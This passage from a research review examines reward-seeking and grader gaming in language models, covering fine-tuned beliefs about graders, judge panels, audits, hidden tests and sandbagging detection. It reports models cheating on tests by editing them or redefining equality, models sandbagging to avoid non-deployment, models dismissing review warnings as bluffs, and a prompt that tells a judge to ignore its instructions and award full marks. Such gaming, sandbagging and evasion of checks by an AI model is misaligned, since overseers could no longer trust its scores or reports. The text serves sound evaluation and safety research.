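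The smaller effect on Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that the model had absorbed the training less deeply. The effect is also harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

### How far the inference goes

The models may have recognised that the documents were invented. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 outputs for signs of this and found one, in which a cheating model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. The search could not detect doubts that a model didn't write down.

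A more serious possibility is that the late o3 checkpoint was better at recalling the documents, not more inclined to please the grader. When asked directly, all the checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences about equally well, but during coding tasks the late checkpoint brought up the documents more often and almost always mentioned the grader's preferences rather than a rival's. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only outputs that recalled a preference correctly. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs did so, so this check can't rule out better recall as the explanation.

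Each rate also comes from a single fine-tuned model. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger. It would have to be far larger to explain why one gap is 16 points and another is 78, but it could explain some of the small differences between tasks.

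The o3 checkpoints all come from one training run. OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, including safety training, so the percentages don't describe the released model. Released models can also seek reward, since the original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points, although the original Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2. Most of the tasks were short coding problems, and developers train models heavily on code that automatic tests score. The effects are probably weaker in ordinary conversation, but the experiments didn't measure them there.

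### When the prompt mentions the reward

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the two preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoints moved towards the grader's preference, but the late one didn't move consistently further. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap over users rose from 56 to 69 points between the two checkpoints, but the gap over OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. When they were in either of the two kinds of message that developers use for instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

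The prompt method was even less stable with GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had gone through safety training. When the preferences were in the user's message, it favoured the grader over the two rivals by 19 and 40 points. Adding one line that hinted at a hidden purpose changed these gaps to −9 and −5. One GPT-5.5 output raised the possibility that the grader's stated preference was a trap.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that the prompt method is unreliable for comparing checkpoints because models can recognise a test. They prefer fine-tuning, partly because it shows reward-seeking rising over the o3 run, as they expected. This is somewhat circular, because they set out to test whether reward-seeking rises. The cheating models support fine-tuning better, because there was independent evidence that their training had taught them to exploit a grader.

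*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of the capabilities training behind o3. The model has to output a number. A hint in the prompt links odd numbers to reward, but following it goes against the instructions. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, however the experimenters worded the instructions. The late checkpoint didn't follow the hint when they relabelled the reward as a cost or a loss, so it was responding to the idea of reward and not to any conspicuous number. It also worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. It still sometimes followed the hint after the experimenters told it that doing so was misaligned and unwanted.

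Readers disagreed about the model's motive, which neither experiment can identify. One argued that a model with hidden long-term aims would not risk exposure for so small a gain, so this model probably cared only about reward on the current task. The reply was that nobody had yet trained the model to look aligned, so it had no reason to expect that seeking reward openly would count against it. The motive matters because a model that seeks reward as a means to other goals may stop behaving well once its graders can no longer affect those goals.

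### Varying the uncertainty

A reward-seeking system should respond to uncertainty about its grader, because it acts on what it expects the grader to reward. In the fine-tuning experiments, each copy learned that the grader had one definite preference, so the rates of 87% and 9% cover only the two extremes. The experiments didn't test copies that were unsure what the grader preferred.

The response in between may well be a sudden jump. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 point, but with probability q the grader checks for honesty and a broken promise costs k points instead. Keeping the promise earns nothing. Breaking it is then worth (1 − q) − qk on average, so a system that maximises its expected reward keeps its promise only if

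$$k > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

If the grader checks one task in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the reward for finishing to deter a system that maximises expected reward. A smaller penalty would have no effect. Researchers could test this directly by implanting different beliefs about the checking rate and finding the rate at which promise-breaking starts to fall.

The toy environment came closer to such a test by varying a stated audit rate. One version of the prompt gave the percentage of responses that "must be checked for compliance with user instructions". The late checkpoint was somewhat sensitive to the percentage, but it still followed the hint when a check was almost certain. This is only weak evidence against random checks, because that line mentioned no penalty. Another version warned that a human would review the reasoning behind any violation. The late checkpoint still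 broke the instructions some of the time and often reasoned that the warning was a bluff, in one case suggesting that there was too much data for anyone to review.

A random check therefore deters a measurement-aware system only if the system believes in it. Random audits during training don't depend on this belief, because they change the rewards the model receives. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the automatic grader checked only the last two. The prompt contained a wrong answer with the correct last two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. The model reached 97.2% correct when the experimenters audited every answer the grader had accepted, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of those answers.

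Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, varied the size of the penalty as well as the chance of an audit. They trained small language models against a flawed reward model and used two stronger reward models as their standard of true quality. With probability p, an audit replaced the flawed score with the true score. If the flawed score was too high by more than a set tolerance, the audit also subtracted a penalty of F for each unit above that tolerance. Rare audits with large penalties were barely better than no audits. When the researchers raised p from 2% to 20% and lowered F to keep the expected penalty pF the same, the model's win rate, according to separate judge models, rose by about 4 percentage points.

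Averaging alone may explain some of this advantage. If z is the flawed score, the expected reward is

$$z - p\rho - pF\max(0,\, \rho - \tau)$$

For a given output, keeping pF fixed holds the last term constant, but the middle term grows with p because each audit also replaces the flawed score. If the reward model overrates an output by one unit, this replacement lowers the output's score by an average of 0.02 at the lower audit rate and 0.20 at the higher one. Blind selection would respond to that difference even if the models had no beliefs about audits. Wang and colleagues also looked for the strategies behind inflated scores and found no text that addressed the grader, so these models were probably not measurement-aware.

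Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with audits aimed at suspicious outputs, meaning those on which two reward models disagreed widely. Per audit, the two methods were about equally effective. The targeted rule triggered an audit when disagreement reached a threshold, which purely random audits don't have, and slightly more outputs than expected fell just below it. Wang and colleagues call this a first sign that models can learn to evade an audit rule they can anticipate.

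## Experiments: optimising against several reward models or judges

Researchers usually test a panel of graders by optimising a language model against the panel's scores, then scoring the model's outputs with a stronger grader from outside the panel. Gao and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2023. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement, and researchers train much smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimise the language model, known as the policy, against the proxies. Typically both scores rise at first, but then the gold score levels off and falls while the proxy score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

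They plot both scores against how far the policy has moved from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old one. For best-of-K selection it is at most

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Choosing the best of 64 candidates moves the policy by 3.2 units, and choosing the best of 12,500 moves it by 8.4. Reinforcement learning can move it much further.

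### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues were the first to use this design to test ensembles for language models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model had 7 billion, and most of their proxies had only 44 million. The five proxies in an ensemble shared a pretrained base and training data, and differed only in their random seeds. In half the experiments, the researchers also flipped a quarter of the preference labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

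With clean labels, choosing the best of up to 12,500 candidates by the ensemble's score gave a final gold score about 30% higher than choosing by a single proxy. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75% (70% in the paper's abstract). The rule for combining scores also mattered more with noisy labels, where selecting by the plain mean led to overoptimisation but selecting by the minimum or by the mean minus a variance penalty did not.

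Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimisation took a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final policy noticeably worse. Most of the benefit came from the first four ensemble members, and a fifth added little.

When the policy trained on the mean of proxies with noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold, so the policy was moving towards outputs that only some of the proxies overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%, which suggests that the penalty worked by discouraging such outputs.

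Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They also asked whether five copies of one pretrained model differ enough from one another. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each model five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

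All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate summaries was best. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. With the largest ensembles, this rose to 87.3% when the members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% when they differed in pretraining. Taking the mean of the members' scores was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

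Even the more diverse ensembles had faults in common. Eisenstein and colleagues found five exploits that reinforcement learning amplified because every member rewarded them:

- a policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists;
- a policy trained on summary quality doubled the length of its summaries;
- the same policy copied much longer passages from the original text;
- a policy trained for factual accuracy wrote much shorter summaries;
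- that policy also left out numbers, which it might otherwise have got wrong.

The preference for lists was not in the human data, where about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. The reward models seem to have made the same mistake on outputs unlike their training data, so disagreement between them did not reveal it, as the theory of shared error predicts.

### Merging the ensemble into one model

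Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers tried to get the same benefit from one. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) made eight copies of some of a model's internal layers and trained them together on preference data. One copy processed every input, and the model selected which of the other seven to use for each input. They then averaged the copies' weights to get a single reward model of ordinary size.

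In reinforcement learning with a base model of 1.1 billion parameters, the best merged versions generally earned higher gold scores than four-model ensembles under Coste and colleagues' three rules. Scoring with them took about a quarter as long. The gold score still fell after its peak, so merging delayed or softened overoptimisation but did not prevent it.

The advantage over a plain average was small. In comparisons by a separate language model, the best merged version won 22.0% of the time against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean, lost 17.6%, and tied otherwise. A version trained with fewer active copies won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. All of the reward models were weak. On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, the ordinary one picked the preferred answer 44.6% of the time, which is below chance, and the best merged one did so 57.6% of the time. It is unclear whether merging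 would help as much with better reward models.

### When the held-out grader is also wrong

These results depend on the held-out grader, which can share errors with the panel. Fu and Xue trained their gold model on the same preference data as the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator, a T5 model, was also trained on the same data as the ensembles. When they used a different language model that had not been trained on these data, they found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, so the main evaluator had probably made the ensembles look safer than they were.

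Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out graders from different model families. The graders' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, answers that one grader rated highly tended to get lower ratings from the other, so a study's conclusion could depend on which grader the researchers held out.

Afrin and Shihab therefore based their most careful audit on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges. A small model wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem, and each panel chose one. This let them compare panel sizes on the same candidates, averaging the results over all panels of each size.

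The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the value of the chosen answer by about 0.11 less, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. None of the more elaborate rules for combining the judges' scores chose correct answers significantly more often than the plain mean.

The audit also shows that a panel of poor judges can do little. Only about 37% of the test problems had a correct candidate, and the full panel's mean score picked one on 10% of all problems, so it missed nearly three-quarters of the problems it could have got right. The small model got only about 3% of its attempts right, so these figures may be very different with a stronger model.

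In an earlier audit by the same researchers, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Both of its two-judge panels came from one family, so the audit can't show whether mixing families helps. A pilot experiment that trained models on the judges' preferences was too small to show an effect either way.

### What reinforcement learning does to a single judge

Developers increasingly use prompted language models as graders instead of trained reward models. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them when a judge said that their answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the true answer. Wang calculated a fooled fraction, which is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did before training and 1 if it accepts all of them:

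$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is that share before training. The results for a policy with half a billion parameters were as follows, with the fooled fraction averaged over steps 101 to 150:

| Judge | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
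| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool. Across families, size was a poor guide, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Accuracy before training was a better guide, but judges with similar accuracy could still end up with very different results. The 3B and 7B Qwen judges ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 84% and 89% of the time, but ended up at 0.82 and 0.37.

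The judges aren't the only reason this small policy's accuracy failed to rise, since it didn't clearly improve when Wang rewarded it for correct answers either. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by about 5 percentage points when rewarded for correct answers, but not detectably under any judge.

Wang tested whether a second judge from another family would have caught the wrong answers that the first accepted, but did not train against a panel. Answers that fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the 3B Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. The negative figure means that the Llama judge accepted them less often than ordinary wrong answers. Answers that fooled the two stronger Qwen judges fooled the Llama judge more often, with fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. However, some of the answers counted as fooling the strongest judge were correct,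 and the checking program had misread them.

A second judge would therefore have helped a lot, but less against answers that had fooled a good judge. This is plausible because most of those answers were fluent solutions with one mistake. In one solution, every step was right except the last sum, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Wang also cites an experiment by Zhou in which errors learned against one family of judges carried over to others.

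### Which loophole the policy finds

A judge may have many faults, and training exploits only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that researchers can often predict the first one. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". They multiplied how often the starting policy produces each kind by how often the judge accepts it. They call this product the exposure:

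$$\text{exposure} = \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the first one it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The loophole that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of the 12, and the one that the policy produced most often in only two. For six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of loopholes in which the one with higher exposure had the lower value on one of exposure's two factors, and they recorded their predictions in advance. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

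Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group, so tricking the judge is most advantageous when the honest answers fail. A worthless answer that the judge accepted was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant these answers in the policy's earlier training data. Without planting, the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. One kind of planted answer imitated a system message with an instruction for the grader to approve. The researchers supplied this text and training only made it more common, so its presence does not show that the policy understood its grader.

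Their measurements also show that a panel of judges would block some tricks but not others. The 7B Qwen2.5 judge accepted the curly bracket on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. A newer and larger Qwen3.6 judge accepted the bracket on 85% and "Thought process:" on 3%. If an answer had to pass both judges, "Thought process:" would get through on at most 3% of problems, but the bracket would get through on at least 54%, because the two judges' acceptances must overlap on at least that many. Adding xVerify, a model built specifically to check answers, as a third judge would block both tricks almost completely, because it accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems.

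Training can also move a policy from one loophole to another. In three of four runs with a suitable pair of loopholes, the policy later replaced the first with one that the judge accepted more often. If the same happens with a panel's average score, optimisation alone might move a policy from a loophole that fools one judge to an error that most of them share.

### Do different model families make different mistakes?

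Few developers can afford to pretrain several models just to get a diverse panel. Using models from different companies is much easier, but may add less diversity than it seems to. In Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven families, errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all between judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

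Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Panels of people made more independent errors, and Kohli estimated that ten annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same kinds of task.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a larger effect of shared origins than Kohli did. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture made substantially more similar errors. So did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. Replacing a panel's weak judges with strong ones therefore reduces their errors, but may make the remaining errors harder for another judge to catch.

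These correlations can make a vote less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Kohli's panel also did clearly worse than its best judge on two of three datasets and tied with it on the third.

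These studies don't show that a developer should optimise against the best judge alone, because nothing in them searched for the judges' errors. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, where a policy's candidates competed for the highest score, the best single judge overstated the winner by about 0.10 more than the panel's average did. It also picked correct answers slightly less often, although that difference could be due to chance. A panel helps under selection partly because it prevents any one judge's unusual mistakes from deciding the winner, and ordinary accuracy doesn't measure this benefit. Developers also need verified answers to find out which judge is best.

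### Metrics that work in different ways

Graders that work in different ways may share fewer errors than language models from different companies. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) tested this with metrics for grammar-correction software. Some metrics use models trained on human ratings, one measures whether a correction makes a sentence more predictable, and others use a language model's score.

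The researchers designed an attack on each type. One returned "The weather is mild." whatever the input, which earned top marks for grammar and fluency from a metric that gave meaning a weight of only 2%. Another changed a single word to make the sentence more predictable. A third looked up a well-written sentence on a similar subject, and a fourth told the language model to ignore its instructions and award a 5.

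Each attack beat the leading correction systems on most or all of the metrics it targeted, but usually did badly on the others. Goto and colleagues ranked ten real systems and the four attacks by their average rank across metrics. No attack came first, but with three metrics the look-up attack came fifth of 14, ahead of six real systems.

With nine metrics, the attack that gave instructions to the language model ranked sixth, ahead of five real systems, even though it output the same useless sentence every time. Six of the nine metrics were language-model scores, from three models used in two ways, and the attack came first on five of those six. Adding more metrics of the same kind had given their shared weakness more weight in the combined ranking.

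The experiment supports using metrics that work in different ways, but it is a mild test because each attack was built to fool one kind of metric. The researchers left attacks on all the metrics at once to future work. A sentence chosen to score fairly well on every metric could probably rank higher.

### Drawing the judge at random

An evaluator could also pick a judge at random for each answer or batch of answers. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, keeps the same judge model but randomly varies the wording of its instructions on each call, so that a policy can't fit one fixed prompt. Kohli found that rewording the instructions hardly changed the correlation between judges' errors, which suggests that many of those errors come from the models themselves.

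None of these experiments trained a policy with randomly drawn judges and compared the result with training on a fixed judge or a panel's average. In theory, blind selection should respond to a randomly drawn judge much as it responds to the panel's average, but this assumes that training uses the raw scores. Both Wang and Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, which subtracts the average score of a group of responses from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This changes how random draws compare with the panel's average.

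Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard problem. One contains a trick that fools one of five judges, and all five judges reject the other seven answers. If the judges' scores are averaged, the answer with the trick scores 0.2 and the others score 0. After GRPO rescales the scores, that answer's advantage is 2.47, the same as if it had fooled all five judges. If the evaluator instead picks one judge at random to score all eight answers, the answer's advantage is 2.47 one time in five and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.49.

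On hard problems, where Lyu and colleagues found all of the exploitation, a random draw could therefore discourage narrow tricks much better than averaging does. Requiring all five judges to approve would remove the reward for this trick.

Indirect evidence suggests that unpredictable errors are harder to exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simulated monitors with purely random errors worked as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Randomly selecting from a few judges wouldn't make errors fully random, since each judge would still make its usual mistakes when selected.

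### What awareness could add

All of these training experiments are evidence about blind selection. Most of the policies were small (at most 1.5 billion parameters in Coste et al., Wang et al. and Lyu et al.). The researchers did not tell the policies how their graders worked or check whether the policies had figured it out.

Awareness could make shared errors easier to find by changing the first factor in the exposure formula. Lyu and colleagues' policies earned between 234 and 804 rewards from a trick before its use rose sharply. Without planting, all 14 tricks together would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per training step, even from a judge that accepted every one, so earning 234 rewards would have taken at least 7,800 steps.

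Suppose a policy reads a description of its judge, infers that a lone bracket might pass, and gives that as one answer in ten. With 256 answers per step and a judge that accepts the bracket 69% of the time, the policy would earn 234 rewards for brackets in about 13 steps.

The same reasoning matters more for a panel. Tricks that fool every judge are presumably rarer than tricks that fool one, so blind selection should take longer to find them. A measurement-aware system could skip much of that search by working out what its judges have in common. If the judges are language models, it could also test arguments on itself. Accurate models tend to make similar errors, so an argument that convinces the system has a fair chance of convincing its judges.

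None of these experiments tests this hypothesis. The closest is the grammar study, in which people who knew how each metric worked designed successful attacks without any training, but they targeted one kind of metric at a time. Højmark and colleagues showed that some models act on what they believe a grader rewards, but they gave those models beliefs about a single grader's preferences and did not ask them to defeat a panel.

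Researchers could combine the two approaches by fine-tuning one copy of a model on documents that accurately describe a weakness shared by all the judges, and another copy on equally long documents about the judges that don't mention it. They would then train both copies against the same panel and count how many scored answers each needed before it began to exploit the weakness. Repeating this with a single judge would show whether knowing about the weakness reduces a panel's advantage over one judge or speeds up gaming regardless of the number of judges.

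## Experiments: hidden, resampled and perturbed tests

An evaluator who suspects that a model knows too much about a test can hide the test, change its questions, perturb the model, or score the model's output in several wordings. All four methods make the score harder to predict, but they stop different kinds of gaming.

### Hiding the tests

Automatic tests usually can't distinguish code that solves a problem from code that merely gets past the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by using tests that contradict the written specification. It takes tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects), and uses a language model to alter their tests. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test expects it to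 reject 7. The instructions tell models to follow the specification and to stop if they find a faulty test. A model can pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

In one version of the benchmark, a single expected value was wrong. In the other, an extra test contradicted an existing one, so no program could pass both without cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value. Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that checked for the test's inputs, or that counted its own calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input. A few redefined equality so that any comparison with the expected value returned true.

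When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files, cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero. This was nearly guaranteed, because a model that can't see a test's false expectation is unlikely to meet it. Most of the rare passes came from code that models had made general enough to handle unexpected tests. Because hiding the tests removed the opportunity to cheat, the experiment can't show whether it also reduced the models' tendency to do so.

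Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, probably because programmers use tests to learn what the code should do as well as to check whether it works. Making the tests readable but not editable restored performance on those tasks. It prevented cheating especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but models could still recognise the tests' inputs or redefine equality.

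Two simpler changes also reduced cheating a lot in some models. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter wording in the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench equivalent, letting models stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Feedback can undo some of the benefit of hiding tests. When the tests were visible, letting models submit several times and see which tests failed raised their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. If a model can see its failures on a hidden test, it can use them to work out how to pass, so the test leaks much as a leaderboard does. Some models also search for hidden tests, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did.

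A hidden score can also reveal gaming during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model received one file that stated the problem and another that tested the answer, and it could edit both. It earned a reward when the test passed. A hidden check recalculated the arithmetic using the original problem, so the researchers could count every answer that earned the reward without solving the problem.

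Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained on this reward directly. Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. In the same reward training, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then peaked at 80% to 90%, and they exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

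The hidden check exposed this gaming but did not discourage it, because it was not used in training. In this game a developer could train on the hidden check because it is exact, but most real tasks have no exact check. Training on a second imperfect grader would give the model many scored attempts at finding that grader's faults too.

### Replacing the questions

Evaluators can replace a test's questions in two main ways. They can turn each question into a template and draw new names and numbers for it, or they can use material that appeared after the model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench takes the second approach and keeps adding recent problems from programming competitions.

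A drop in score on the new questions can reveal memorisation. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the old questions, and answers the rest as accurately as it answers new ones. Then

$$s_{\text{old}} = m + (1-m)\,s_{\text{new}}, \qquad m = \frac{s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}}}{1 - s_{\text{new}}}$$

A fall from 90% to 80% therefore suggests that the model had memorised half of the old questions. The fall is only 10 points because the model would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway.

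Memorisation is harder to detect in stronger models because their scores drop less on new questions. If a model gets 95% of new questions right and has memorised half of the old ones, its score falls by only 2.5 points. With 400 questions in each version, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the fall could well be chance. To tell the two apart, evaluators need many more questions or harder ones.

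A model may score lower on new questions because they are harder, not because it memorised the old ones. In 2024, researchers at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates for the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, and models generally scored lower when the numbers changed. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, or a model may have learned a method that works only on familiar-looking problems. To separate these explanations, evaluators need old and new questions on which people, or models that have seen neither set, score equally well.

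New questions don't help against a trick that works on every question. The models in Countdown-Code trained on 4,000 problems that all follow one template. Qwen2.5-7B learned to rewrite the test file so that it always reported success, which works whatever the numbers are. Qwen2.5-3B learned to change the target to a number it could reach, which works on almost any problem. The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Likewise, code that redefines equality can get past any test that compares its output with an expected value, and flattery that impresses a judge may do so whatever the question.

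New questions are no better than old ones at exposing a model that deliberately does badly on a whole subject, since it scores low on both. Shuffling the answer options can help. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that small models told to sandbag tended to choose certain answer positions when the order changed. It also warns that a more capable model could imitate a normal pattern of answers.

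### Adding noise to the model

An evaluator who suspects sandbagging can add random noise to the model's weights. This usually lowers the score of a model that is performing at its full ability. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt whatever is suppressing the ability before it damages the ability itself, which raises the score.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, were the first to report this effect as a way to detect sandbagging. They added independent, normally distributed noise to a model's weights and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, measuring accuracy at each step. They repeated this with five sets of random numbers and calculated an improvement ratio:

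$$\phi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy with noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

Honest models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, while sandbagging models had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3. Most of the sandbagging models were following an instruction to do badly, but two were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

In the most realistic test, Mistral Large had no instruction to do badly. While looking for an evaluation script, it found a note from the developers saying they would not deploy the model if it did too well at mathematics. It then got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and some of its written reasoning mentioned holding back to protect its deployment. Two noisy copies of the model got all 30 right, and their reasoning didn't mention the note's incentives.

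Each ratio uses the best of about 500 noisy measurements, so even an honest model will usually have a ratio a little above 1 by luck. On a multiple-choice test, the ratio can also rise without the model recovering any knowledge. A model that gives wrong answers on purpose might score 5% on a test with four options per question. Noise that reduced it to guessing would raise its score to 25%, a ratio of 5. The Mistral Large result doesn't have the guessing problem, because its mathematics questions had no answer options.

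Later tests have been much less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic had a red team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged on some tasks. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly. It wrongly accused all three honest models, partly because the red team had given them odd but harmless habits. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average.

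The blue team did not use noise during the contest. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to be much use in practice. The ratios had standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076, so if their distributions were approximately normal, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than an ordinary one only about two times in three. When models were merely told to sandbag, the same researchers typically saw ratios of about 2.

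Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance on that task in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do, because fine-tuning reveals the ability whether or not the model was underperforming deliberately.

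*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested noise on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Noise failed to recover the hidden ability in any of them, while fine-tuning succeeded. The paper's own method finds the direction in which a model's internal activity differs between honest answers and sandbagging, then sets the activity along that direction to its honest value. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest accuracy.

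In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until they had moved the activity about 61% of the way to its honest value, then rose sharply. This threshold could explain why noise fails, since small random changes may rarely cross it. Their method makes the right change directly, but it needs examples of the same model answering honestly, which an evaluator who doesn't trust the model may not have.

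Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, compared noise with fine-tuning on four newer models that they had prompted to sandbag. These are the models' average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Sandbagging | With noise | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
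| Mistral 24B | 24% | 33% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47% | 46% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 41% | 74% |

On Qwen3, noise recovered as much hidden ability as fine-tuning did. It recovered some in Mistral and Llama, and none in GPT-OSS. These are averages over five trials, whereas Tice and colleagues took the best of many measurements. The trials on Llama had a standard deviation of 19 points, so some probably recovered much more than the average. Two password-locked Mistral models scored only about 16% with noise. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised their scores to 58% and 51%.

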